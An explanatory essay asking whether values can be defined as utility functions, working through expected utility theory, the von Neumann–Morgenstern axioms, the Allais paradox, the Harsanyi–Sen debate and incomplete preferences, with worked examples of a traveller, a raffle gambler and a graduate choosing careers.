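# Can values be defined as utility functions?

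## What it would mean for values to be a utility function

In economics, decision theory and artificial intelligence, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent ranks its options by the number it can expect from each. Economists use utility functions to model shoppers and investors, and computer scientists use them to specify what a program should aim at. Some writers also define values in general as utility functions, whether the values belong to people, companies or machines. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers dispute that definition, partly because the word "values" already has several meanings.

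### Three readings of one sentence

The sentence "this chess program values its queen" can mean different things. A spectator may mean only that the program gives up pawns, bishops and even a rook before it gives up the queen. An engineer who has read the code may mean that the program stores the number 9 for a queen and 5 for a rook, and adds up these numbers when it searches for its next move. A chess teacher may mean that the queen is worth keeping, and that the program is right to keep it.

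A chess program that stores no value for its queen and only searches many moves ahead for checkmate will still tend to protect the queen, since the side that loses its queen usually loses the game. A program that stores a value of 9 for the queen may still sacrifice it when its search finds a forced win. Neither the tendency to protect the queen nor the stored value shows that winning at chess is worth anything to anyone.

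Economists have long disagreed about whether a preference is a pattern in choices or a state of mind behind them. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the first position behaviourism, the view that preferences and beliefs are only constructs that re-describe what people do. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real phenomena that nobody observes directly, like electrons in physics. If mentalism is right, two systems could have made the same choices so far and still have different preferences.

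### Two claims that can come apart

The utility account of values is the claim that an agent's values are the utility function over outcomes that it maximises, regardless of what the agent is made of or what it feels. A further claim, the special-case claim, is that human values are one instance of this kind and differ from other instances only in their content (friendship, fairness, food) and their implementation in the brain.

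One can accept the utility account and reject the special-case claim. A definition of "triangle" does not settle whether a particular field has three sides. Similarly, someone may agree that values, strictly speaking, are a utility function, and find one in a chess program, but conclude that human beings have none, or only something close to one.

If values are utility functions, humans may not have values. Experiments have found that people violate the axioms of utility theory and so lack consistent utility functions, as Sotala (2016) notes in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. He considers this far from the most serious problem and is more troubled that the theory treats each preference as a black box, which leaves out the reasons behind it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that some human values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them against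 each other. Someone persuaded by these points could still define machines' values as utility functions. It would then be doubtful whether humans have values, which is odd because the word got its meaning from them.

Conversely, someone may grant that a person's considered choices fit a utility function but deny that a machine has values because it feels nothing. Defenders of the utility account tend to find this anthropocentric. A definition of values is anthropocentric, as the term is used here, if only a creature with human feelings could satisfy it. An example would be "To value something is to grieve when it is gone", at least if the grief has to be human.

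Sotala proposes that human values are mental representations that encode the brain's estimate of future reward through affect, the felt pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience or thought. A machine could make the same estimate without affect. His definition covers only human values, so it doesn't rule out values in anything else. If it were extended to all values, it would exclude every system without feeling, but not animals that feel.

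The utility account does not require feelings. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay on distinguishing ends from means, describes an ideal decision system that has only a list of outcomes (a sister lives, a sister dies), a list of actions (give her penicillin or do not) and a function that maps each outcome to a number. The account is general because it leaves feelings out, but an anthropocentric definition could still be the correct one if values depend on human-like feelings.

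### Outcome, preference, utility, reward and cost-to-go

An outcome is a way things could turn out, described in as much detail as the agent's preferences require. If a traveller cares only about whether she gets home, "home" and "not home" are enough. If she also cares how long the trip takes, the outcomes need more detail, such as home after three hours, after five, or after eight. A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. This traveller ranks three hours above five and five above eight.

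A utility function puts numbers on those outcomes. Suppose every hour on the road is equally bad for her, so that getting home after three hours scores −3 and getting home after eight scores −8. She can take a train that needs exactly five hours, or she can drive. The drive takes three hours if the motorway is clear, which has a probability of 0.8, and eight hours if there is a closure. The train's expected utility is −5. The drive's is:

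0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × (−8) = −4

So she drives. If she had instead scored each outcome as 100 points minus ten for every hour, the drive would score 60 and the train 50, and she would still drive. Changing the zero point or the size of the unit makes no difference to what she does.

A reward is a number added to an agent's total at a single step, and a stage cost is a number subtracted from it. The traveller's stage cost is 1 for each hour on the road. Over a whole journey, the stage costs add up to the negative of the outcome's utility.

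The cost-to-go function gives the total future cost expected from a state under a given way of acting. When the traveller sets off by car, it is 4, because she expects to travel for four more hours. If she had chosen the train, it would be 5. If the radio reports a closure ten minutes into the drive, the cost-to-go jumps to nearly 8, although her ranking of outcomes hasn't changed and she wants to be home just as much.

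Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, uses the same quantity with the sign reversed and calls it a value function. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wrote in their 1998 textbook that "rewards are in a sense primary, whereas values, as predictions of rewards, are secondary" (quoted in Roff 2020, *Expected Utilitarianism*). The Bellman equation relates each of these predictions to the next one. The name can be confusing because the utility account identifies values with the function over outcomes, which in this example is the traveller's scoring of whole journeys.

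Preferences also differ from the instructions, interests and values that people want machines to respect. IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in treating all four as distinct targets for AI systems. For example, the traveller may prefer the motorway, instruct her navigation device to avoid tolls, and have an interest in stopping to sleep.

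### How "utility" lost its psychology

In ordinary English, utility means usefulness. Broome (1991) recounts in *Utility* that Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher behind utilitarianism, narrowed the word to mean an object's tendency to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", which Bentham treated as the same thing. In this sense, a loaf of bread has utility because it tends to give pleasure to the person who eats it. Economists later used the word for the person's good itself. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome says he thinks they should not have changed its meaning.

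If utility is an amount of pleasure, somebody has to be able to measure it. The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with the amount in another. One mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, he wrote, and nobody would ever discover the difference. Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, start from this passage and trace the removal of psychology from economics to the end of such comparisons, though Jevons himself was still writing about feelings.

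Mainstream economics before Vilfredo Pareto rested on theoretical and experimental psychology, according to *The road not taken* (Bruni and Sugden, 2007). At the beginning of the twentieth century, Pareto, an Italian economist, reformulated it as a separate science of rational choice. Utility could then be just an index of preference. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 7 and 1. The gaps between the numbers don't show how much she enjoys her tea.

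In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) gave the best-known statement of the new attitude, defining economics as the study of behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means that have alternative uses. Under this definition, an economist can take the ends as given and leave others to explain their origin. Robbins wanted a clear line between economics and psychology, and *Robbins, positivism and the demarcation of economics from psychology* defends his reasons as still worth taking seriously. In 1938, Paul Samuelson went further and tried to build consumer theory on choices alone.

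This history is why "utility function" now sounds free of psychology, and so like a promising basis for a definition of values that covers machines. But Pareto and Robbins left pleasure out to define the scope of economics, and their choice is not evidence that values have nothing to do with pleasure. The older meaning has also come back. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) separates "decision utility", the weight of an outcome in a decision, from "experienced utility", which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, as in Bentham. The utility account of values concerns decision utility, which can differ from experienced utility even within one person, because people misremember how past episodes felt and so can prefer an option that is plainly worse.

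### A mathematical word and a moral one

Roff, a research analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, objects to what she calls loaded language in AI. Researchers speak of utility functions, value functions and agents that "ought" to maximise "value". They then speak of "beneficial" or "value-aligned" AI, and the mathematical terms take on a moral sense. She traces this overlap to the history of the terms, arguing that Richard Bellman's work on sequential decisions drew on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and that their idea of utility goes back to Bentham. She concludes that utility means the same thing in ethics and in mathematics.

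Broome also objects to sliding between the two senses, but he draws the opposite conclusion about content. In economic theory, one thing has more utility than another for a person if and only if she prefers it. This doesn't imply that it is good for her. Suppose the goodness of someone's day is the number of hours she spends on deep problems in philosophy. Then one certain hour has the same expected good as an even chance of two hours or none, but she may reasonably prefer the certain hour. If she does, the certain hour must have higher expected utility, so her utility cannot simply be her good.

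Kenneth Arrow made a related point in 1951 about the utility scale in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which derives a utility function from consistent preferences between gambles. He observed that one could replace that scale with its square and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of her utility on the new scale, with no change in her behaviour.

Broome has the stronger argument. A word's history does not determine what it means now, and Roff skips the decades in which economists stopped using "utility" to mean pleasure when she traces the term from Bentham to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Her practical warning still holds, though, and Broome gives good evidence for it. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi drew a conclusion for ethics from a technical label. He argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's function, "as its name shows", is a utility function,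 and that it therefore measures how much subjective importance a person attaches to her goals.

In its technical sense, the utility account therefore doesn't determine whether an agent's values are good. A torturer who consistently maximises suffering has values under this definition, just as a nurse does.

Another proposed remedy is to stop using the phrase "human values" in technical discussion. *Don't use the phrase "human values"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the phrase conflates what people prefer with what is morally good, and leaves unclear whether "human" refers to the speaker, most people, or people as they would be after reflection. The post recommends writing "preferences" and specifying whose they are, or "moral goodness" when that is the topic. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, likewise suspect that some of the apparent agreement about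 aligning AI with human preferences is merely verbal.

*The ambiguity of “human values” is a feature, not a bug* defends using "human values" as a placeholder for something in people that is distinct from preferences, morals, goals and affect, and that has no better name until someone understands the mind well enough to say what it is. That is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but nobody can check whether a placeholder is a utility function. A commenter in the same debate pointed out that the vagueness also leaves trade-offs open, since the fact that human minds can want chocolate cake does not settle how much cake matters compared with avoiding disease. A utility function has to settle this, because its numbers fix how much of one thing the agent would give up for another.

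### Four questions for any case

Anyone who credits a system with a utility function, and calls that function its values, owes an answer to four questions.

- Does a utility function fit the system's behaviour? The traveller's choices fit one unless they run in a circle, for instance if she prefers the train to the car, the car to the bus and the bus to the train. A fitted utility function is one that an observer ascribes to a system because it matches the behaviour, with no claim that anything inside the system represents it.
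- Is it the only one? Changes of zero and unit do not count as rivals. But "she wants to be home" and "she hates driving" both fit a fast drive down a clear motorway, and they rank other outcomes differently.
- Does it predict new behaviour? A comfortable hotel at the halfway point would separate those two hypotheses. A traveller who merely hates driving might stop there for the night, while one who wants to be home would drive past.
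- Is it what the agent cares about? The traveller's navigation device also picks the route with the fewest expected hours, and a function that counts hours will predict its choices on roads it has never had to compare before. Few people would say that the device cares whether she gets home. On the utility account it does value short journeys, and a critic has to name what is missing.

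## A gambler choosing between lotteries

The traveller's utility function was given as minus one for every hour on the road. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* shows how to work out such numbers from an agent's preferences, if those preferences are consistent. This theorem is the main reason to expect that very different kinds of agents could have utility functions.

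When the theorem appeared in the 1940s, many economists followed Pareto in treating utility as only a ranking of outcomes. A ranking can't be averaged, so on that view "expected utility" is meaningless. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an introduction to decision theory, credits the philosopher Frank Ramsey with solving this problem. In 1926, Ramsey noticed that an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal more about her utilities than just their order. Von Neumann later rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Morgenstern.

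### Four axioms

Suppose the prizes in a raffle are a car, a motorcycle and an umbrella, and a gambler prefers them in that order. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to 1. A ticket with a 70% chance of the car and a 30% chance of the umbrella is a lottery, and so is a ticket that is certain to win the motorcycle. A prize can also be a ticket in another lottery.

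The ticket pL + (1 − p)M gives the gambler lottery L with probability p and lottery M otherwise. L ≽ M means he finds L at least as good as M, and L ∼ M means he is indifferent between them. He knows the odds, because von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probabilities as long-run frequencies rather than his own guesses.

Textbooks usually state the theorem's conditions as four axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The gambler can compare any two tickets.
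- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. His preferences don't run in a circle.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is a probability p such that M ∼ pL + (1 − p)N. Some chance of the car, with the umbrella as a consolation prize, is exactly as good to him as the motorcycle. Someone who wants a car but would not accept even the tiniest risk of death to get one breaks this axiom.
- Independence: L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every lottery N and every p above 0. If he prefers the car to the motorcycle, he also prefers "the car on heads, the umbrella on tails" to "the motorcycle on heads, the umbrella on tails". Tails brings him the umbrella either way, so it should not affect his choice.

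Von Neumann and Morgenstern listed the axioms differently, leaving independence implicit in how they set up the problem. They thought completeness was the axiom most open to doubt, and some philosophers reject it.

If the gambler's preferences satisfy all four axioms, then there is a function u that gives every outcome x a number, such that for any two lotteries:

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)·u(x)

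Here L(x) is the probability of outcome x in lottery L, so each side of the inequality is an expected utility. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function satisfies the four axioms.

### Building the function

The proof constructs the utility function from the gambler's choices. It assigns a utility of 0 to the worst prize, the umbrella, and 1 to the best, the car. The gambler then chooses between the motorcycle and a ticket that wins either the car or the umbrella. He takes the motorcycle if the ticket has a 50% chance of winning the car, and the ticket if the chance is 90%. Continuity guarantees that he is indifferent at some probability in between. If that probability is 70%, the motorcycle has a utility of 0.7.

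Another ticket gives him a 50% chance of the motorcycle and a 50% chance of the umbrella. By independence, he won't mind if the organiser replaces the motorcycle with something equally good to him, such as the 70% ticket for the car. That leaves him with a 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% chance of the car, and the umbrella otherwise. Any ticket reduces to some chance of the car in this way, and that chance is its expected utility. Since he prefers the car to the umbrella, he picks whichever ticket reduces to the higher chance.

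The function therefore predicts choices he hasn't faced yet. He should prefer a 40% chance of the car to a 50% chance of the motorcycle, because the expected utilities are 0.40 and 0.35. If he doesn't, he has violated an axiom or changed his mind.

The function is also unique, apart from its zero point and its unit. Let v be any other function whose expected value ranks all lotteries in the same order. Since he is indifferent between the motorcycle and the 70% ticket, v must satisfy:

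v(motorcycle) = 0.7 × v(car) + 0.3 × v(umbrella)

So v also puts the motorcycle 70% of the way from the umbrella to the car. The same holds for every other prize, which means v = a·u + b for some constants a > 0 and b.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared measuring utility to measuring temperature. At first people could only say that one body was warmer than another, so any numbers in the right order would do. Gas thermometers then fixed the relative size of temperature differences, and thermodynamics eventually supplied an absolute zero. Their theorem puts utility on a scale roughly like Celsius, where the relative size of differences is meaningful but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. It therefore gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's, and they stressed that they were considering only one person at a time.

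### A theorem without feelings

The axioms require only that a ranking be complete and consistent, not that whoever makes it be conscious or feel pleasure, pain or longing. A company's board can rank lotteries over profits and lawsuits, and a program can rank lotteries over positions on a chessboard. If their rankings satisfy the axioms, the board and the program each have a utility function in the same sense as the gambler. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered organisations as well as individuals, and called it a question of fact how often either is unable to rank two alternatives.

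This is the best argument for the utility account of values. The function describes which trades the agent would accept at any odds, without reference to how the agent feels. A critic can't refute the argument just by pointing out that human preferences come with feelings, because the theorem would apply to humans just as well if their preferences came without them.

The book does discuss feelings, though outside the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that every measurement ultimately rests on some immediate sensation, and that for utility this is the "immediate sensation of preference", which they compared to the sensation of warmth. The comparison partly helps the utility account, since a thermometer can register warmth without feeling it. But skin and thermometers respond to the same physical quantity, and the theorem doesn't show that a gambler's ranking and a chess program's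 ranking share anything beyond their form. The theorem also starts from preferences, so it can't settle which systems have them, and a behaviourist and a mentalist about preference can both accept every step of the proof.

### What do the numbers measure?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had "practically defined" numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". The gambler's 0.7 is chosen to make expected-value calculations work. It shouldn't be read as a strength of desire, as if he wanted the motorcycle 70% as much as he wants the car.

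They also asked whether a person might enjoy or dislike taking a chance in itself. Suppose the gambler can win the motorcycle either in a single draw with a 25% chance or by tossing heads twice in a row. The theorem treats these as the same lottery. If he prefers the coins because he likes the suspense, he breaks the rule that only the final probabilities matter. They thought the rule plausible unless economists had "a much more refined system of psychology" than the one then available, and concluded that their theory could not express a "specific utility of gambling" without contradiction.

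In his 1954 article *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that economists were using the term "measurable utility" for two different quantities. They measured these by different operations, and the results need not agree. Older economists had hoped to measure satisfaction, and relied on introspection to judge whether one gain in satisfaction was larger than another. The new utility came from choices between risky prospects and was meant to predict more such choices. The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* likewise describes this new utility as cardinal, meaning that the sizes of differences in utility are meaningful, only where lotteries are concerned.

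In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of wealth grows with its logarithm. A gambler with £1,000 and logarithmic utility can bet £500 on a fair coin. If he bets, he ends up with £500 or £1,500, and that prospect is only as good to him as having £866 for certain, so he declines. The theorem supports only the claim that he turns down bets like this one, in a pattern that fits a logarithm. It doesn't support the natural explanation that losing £500 would hurt him more than winning £500 would please him, which is a claim about satisfaction, the older sense of utility.

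### Harsanyi, Sen and Weymark

What the numbers measure became important in ethics because Harsanyi used them to argue for utilitarianism, the view that the best state of affairs is the one with the largest sum of well-being. One of his two theorems assumes that each person's ranking of lotteries and the overall ranking both satisfy the axioms. It also assumes that a lottery is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. It follows that a sum of individual utilities can represent overall good. In his other theorem, Harsanyi reaches a similar sum by imagining an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society.

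The economist Amartya Sen objected that these are sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and that Harsanyi had not shown that such utilities measure well-being. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen kept only the mathematics of the second theorem and thought that neither theorem had much to do with utilitarianism proper. John Weymark later formalised the objection. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark 2005) re-examines a version in which expected utility theory yields only an order, so any transformation of u that preserves the order represents the gambler's preferences equally well.

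In the raffle, replacing u with w = exp(u), or e raised to the power u, gives the umbrella a score of 1, the motorcycle about 2.01 and the car about 2.72. Ranking tickets by the expected value of w would change some of the gambler's choices. But if he ranks them by the expected logarithm of w, he chooses exactly as before, because the logarithm of w is u. Arrow observed that the same method works with the square of u.

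| Scale | Umbrella | Motorcycle | Car | Motorcycle's position between the other two | Rule that yields the same choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 70% | highest expected u |
| w = exp(u) | 1 | 2.01 | 2.72 | 59% | highest expected logarithm of w |
| s = u² | 0 | 0.49 | 1 | 49% | highest expected square root of s |

The step from the umbrella to the motorcycle is more than twice as large as the step from the motorcycle to the car on the scale u, but slightly smaller on the scale s. No choice between raffle tickets could show which scale describes how much he wants the prizes.

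Defenders of Harsanyi reply that u is special because only u, apart from the choice of zero and unit, lets the gambler take a plain expected value. The other scales need a logarithm or a square root to undo the transformation. A physicist could likewise record the exponential of every temperature and put logarithms into all the gas laws, but nobody would conclude that temperature differences are meaningless. Weymark concedes that John Broome and Mathias Risse were right to point to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still does not think their proposal is adequate as a normative argument.

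The reply refutes the claim that the theorem yields only an order, because 70% is the only answer once everyone agrees to use plain expected values. It answers Sen less well, because a simple formula for choosing between lotteries need not contain the quantity that matters for well-being. The popularity of Sen's objection is only weak evidence in its favor. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin, economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse the objection without examining it much, and those who worked along utilitarian lines made little effort to answer it.

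Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi in another way. She suspects that words like "well-being" had no definite quantitative meaning before decision theory, so he could not have got that meaning wrong. She compares the case to a shipment of cubic packages in different sizes. Everyone agrees which of two packages is bigger, but in ordinary usage "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume. Someone who settles on volume makes the phrase more precise without changing the subject. On her view Harsanyi did the same for well-being, although he should have said so.

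Sen would answer that he does have an independent idea of how large the gaps in welfare are, and that it comes from introspection. He imagined a critic complaining that he cannot relate such numbers to observed behaviour, and being told that he shouldn't expect to. Harsanyi accused Sen of recommending utilitarian policies in an elaborate camouflage. Greaves thinks it is too strict to demand a measurement procedure for every term, but too lax to accept any term for which someone claims an intuition. She tentatively concluded that "well-being" was indeterminate.

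A defender of the utility account could apply her argument to the word "values". People can often say what they value more, but they have no settled way of saying how much more, so a definition in terms of lotteries would give them one. But this argument fails if people have an independent sense of how strongly they want things and it disagrees with their choices between lotteries.

### A summary of preferences or a cause of them

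Philosophers disagree about what it means to have a utility function. According to the summary reading, the function is a compact record of the gambler's preferences. "The motorcycle has a utility of 0.7 for him" means that he is indifferent between the motorcycle and the 70% ticket, along with whatever follows from the axioms. This statement can't explain his indifference because it restates it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark about having "practically defined" utility fits this reading well.

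According to the realist reading, the gambler really desires the prizes to different degrees, and these desires combine with his beliefs about the odds to produce his preferences. His choices between lotteries then reveal how strongly he already desired the prizes. This reading fits Ramsey's idea, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes it, that choices under uncertainty are a source of information about an agent's utilities. Realism about utility goes further than mentalism about preference, since someone could hold that preferences are real mental states and that utilities are only numbers that summarise them.

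Suppose Anna and Ben both switch from the motorcycle to the ticket at exactly 70%. Anna wants the motorcycle 70% as much as the car, with the umbrella as the zero point, and doesn't mind risk. On the same scale, Ben wants the motorcycle only half as much as the car, but he dislikes risk, so he holds out for better odds than his desires alone would require. If all their other choices between tickets match, they have the same utility function over prizes. On the summary reading, there is nothing more to say about how much each of them values the prizes, but a realist would say they value the motorcycle differently.

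Evidence from outside the raffle might distinguish Anna from Ben. Perhaps Anna would queue for seven hours to get the motorcycle and ten to get the car, while Ben would queue for five and ten. The theorem still applies if each outcome consists of a prize together with a waiting time. One function that fits Ben's choices then subtracts 0.7 for the first five hours in the queue and only 0.3 for the next five. It reproduces his choices, but if he finds every hour equally tedious and dislikes risk, it misrepresents his values.

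If a utility function only summarizes an agent's choices, any agent that satisfies the axioms has one, whether or not it has a mind, but then the agent's values cannot explain what it does. A utility function that measures how strongly the agent actually desires things does explain behaviour, but the theorem does not show that the agent has one. Someone who says that a company or a program acts as it does because of its utility function therefore needs separate evidence of something inside it that plays the role of desire.

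### When people break the axioms

Even the summary reading requires the axioms to hold, and people sometimes violate independence in a predictable way. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in the early 1950s. In a common version with dollar prizes, a person's winnings depend on which of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn. She chooses between A and B, then separately between C and D.

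| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them millionaires for certain. They also choose D over C, because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. Give $5 million a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0, and let m be the utility of $1 million. Preferring A to B requires:

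m > 0.89m + 0.10, and therefore 0.11m > 0.10

Preferring D to C requires:

0.10 > 0.11m

No value of m satisfies both. The table shows why this pair of choices violates independence. A and B pay the same on tickets 1 to 89, and so do C and D. On the remaining eleven tickets, A matches C and B matches D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

This is a harder problem for the utility account than rescaling. Several sets of numbers described the raffle gambler equally well, but no assignment of utilities to the three amounts of money fits someone who chooses A and D. One can still find a function by redefining the outcomes, for instance by distinguishing "nothing" from "nothing, after turning down a certain million". This accounts for disappointment, but it also makes the theory easier to fit to any choices at all.

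Many defenders of expected utility answer that the axioms state how people ought to choose, not how they do. Their best example is the statistician Leonard Savage, who admitted in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* that his first reaction to Allais's problem had been the inconsistent one. He then laid out the prizes by ticket number, reversed his preference between the last two options, and concluded that he had corrected an error. Other people do not treat their violations as errors. Moscati and Zappia recount in *Between Worlds* that Ellsberg later designed choices between gambles with uncertain outcomes in which several reasonable decision makers deliberately violated Savage's theory.

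The normative defence may be right about rationality, but it weakens the utility account. If the axioms describe an ideal chooser, then the function belongs to that chooser, and the person who picks A and D still has no utility function over these prizes. Defining her values as the function she would have after correcting herself doesn't settle what they are, because she could keep A and switch to C, which would put her utility for $1 million above 10/11, or keep D and switch to B, which would put it below. Independence rules out picking A and D together but is consistent with either correction. To choose between them, she has to ask how much a certain million matters to her compared with a chance of five, which is the question the utility function was supposed to answer.

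### One decision at a time

A gambler who obeys every axiom still makes more than one choice in his life, but the theorem covers only how he ranks the lotteries in front of him at a single moment. Von Neumann and Morgenstern set aside preferences between events at different times as an unnecessary complication, and proposed placing all events at one standard moment, preferably in the near future. They called the connections with saving and interest very interesting but "extremely obscure".

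A standard reply is to treat a whole life as one outcome and a plan for living as one lottery. The gambler then makes only one choice, and the theorem applies to it. But he must be able to rank complete lives, which is far more than he needs to do to buy a raffle ticket. It also matters to him when he learns the result. If he finds out today that he will receive a car next year, he can sell his bicycle and take a job out of town, but he can do neither if the draw is next year, even with the same odds. The theorem can account for this only if the description of each life includes what he knew and when. Adding up rewards from year to year, as reinforcement learning does, requires assumptions about time beyond the four axioms.

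The theorem also assumes one fixed ranking, and people's rankings change. The gambler may give the motorcycle a utility of 0.7 at twenty and 0.2 at forty, when he has two small children. Both rankings can satisfy every axiom, so he can have a utility function at each age. Suppose that at twenty he is considering a motorcycle loan that he would still be repaying at forty. Neither function settles whether he should consider only his present preferences or also give some weight to those he will have later.

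## A person choosing between two careers

The raffle gambler could rank any two tickets, as the completeness axiom requires, but a graduate with job offers from a law firm and an orchestra may be unable to rank the two careers. After weeks of thought, she prefers neither. Then the firm adds £500 a year to its offer. She prefers the new law offer to the old one, but she still doesn't prefer it to the orchestra.

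The example follows the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinetist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Raz called two things incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. If the graduate's preferences are like this, no single utility function represents them, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

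### Why she isn't indifferent

Suppose the graduate were indifferent, so that law was exactly as good to her as music. She prefers a better-paid law career to the original one, so by transitivity she would also prefer the better-paid one to music. She doesn't, so she isn't indifferent. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, uses the same test in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He contrasts a choice between two pots of ten dollar bills with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. One extra bill settles the choice between the pots but may not settle the choice between the egg and the album. If it doesn't, the chooser has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

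People can pick arbitrarily, so the graduate's choice need not reveal what she prefers. A behaviourist about preference might object that it does, since she has to take one of the jobs eventually. If she faced the choice many times, her choices would help distinguish indifference from a gap in her preferences. An indifferent person who had been tossing a coin would choose law every time once the pay went up, while a person with a gap might go on tossing. But people don't face the same career choice repeatedly, so the evidence about careers rests largely on what they say about their choices.

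She may have a complete ranking that she hasn't discovered yet. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) tried to detect incomplete preferences experimentally. They worked out which choices under uncertainty could come from broad classes of complete preferences, and treated any other choice as a sign that the participant couldn't rank the options. Choices that didn't fit expected utility theory often didn't fit flexible models of complete preferences either. People who can't rank two bets may still have a hidden ranking, but if they can't consult it when they choose, it probably isn't what guides them.

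In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that such careers are beyond comparison. She proposes a fourth relation, "on a par", besides better, worse and equally good. One of her reasons is that a tiny improvement does not seem enough to make two comparable careers incomparable. A bad clarinetist's career is plainly worse than the law job, and a series of tiny improvements could turn it into the orchestra job, so the orchestra job should be comparable with the law job too.

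Parity is a relation between the values of things, whereas *Hard Choices Made Harder* describes ambivalence as a state of the person choosing. The utility account of values concerns what an agent prefers, so ambivalence alone is a problem for it, even if one career is in fact better.

### Several utility functions instead of one

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of expected utility theory without completeness, an axiom he found hard to accept even as a norm for rational people. Later theorists represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions. An agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks the first higher. Suppose the graduate has two such functions, one that gives more weight to income and security and another that gives more to making music.

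| Career | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 3 | 1 |
| Music | 1 | 3 |
| Better-paid law | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Both functions rank better-paid law above ordinary law, so she prefers it. They disagree about law and music, with or without the raise. Averaging the functions would lose this pattern. With equal weights, law and music would each score 2, but better-paid law would score 2.1, so she would prefer it to music. With unequal weights, she would prefer one of the original jobs to the other.

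*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) derives this kind of representation from a standard axiom system with completeness removed. The resulting set of expected utilities is convex, so it also contains every weighted average of its members. These averages don't change the graduate's preferences, because they rank two options the same way whenever both of her functions do.

We can still make predictions from a set of functions. If every extra £500 adds 0.1 to the law job's score on both functions, she will choose law if its salary rises by more than £10,000, because law will then score above 3 even on the function that favours music. So a person with incomplete preferences can still have a clear preference when the difference between options is large.

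They also give an answer to a puzzle from Caspar Hare's article "Take the Sugar" (2010). *Hard Choices Made Harder* retells it with holiday vouchers in two opaque boxes, but it works just as well with careers. A fair coin decides which of two sealed envelopes contains the law contract and which contains the music contract. Someone then adds £500 a year to whichever contract is in the left envelope. Each envelope gives the graduate an even chance of either career, and the left one pays more, so she seems to have a reason to take it. Yet she knows that, however the coin landed, she would have no preference between the two contracts if she saw what was in each envelope.

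If the money adds 0.1 to either career, the left envelope has an expected score of 2.1 on both functions and the right envelope has 2. She should take the left one, as Hare recommends. But then she prefers the left envelope while certain that she would stop preferring it if she saw what was in both. Defenders of incomplete preferences have to accept some oddity of this sort, since *Hard Choices Made Harder* argues that no decision theory for agents with such preferences can satisfy all of a few constraints that each look plausible.

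Mistaking a gap for indifference has practical consequences too. Some AI systems let their human supervisors report that they are unsure which of two actions is better. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points out that these systems treat such a report as meaning either that the supervisor doesn't know or that the actions are about equally good, and then build a single ranking. A supervisor torn between two objectives means neither. Eckersley would let the machine's objective have gaps as well, though he admits that this leaves open what the machine should do when it reaches one. It could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or look for a clearly better action, but he considers none of these ideal.

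### Trading down from the better-paid job

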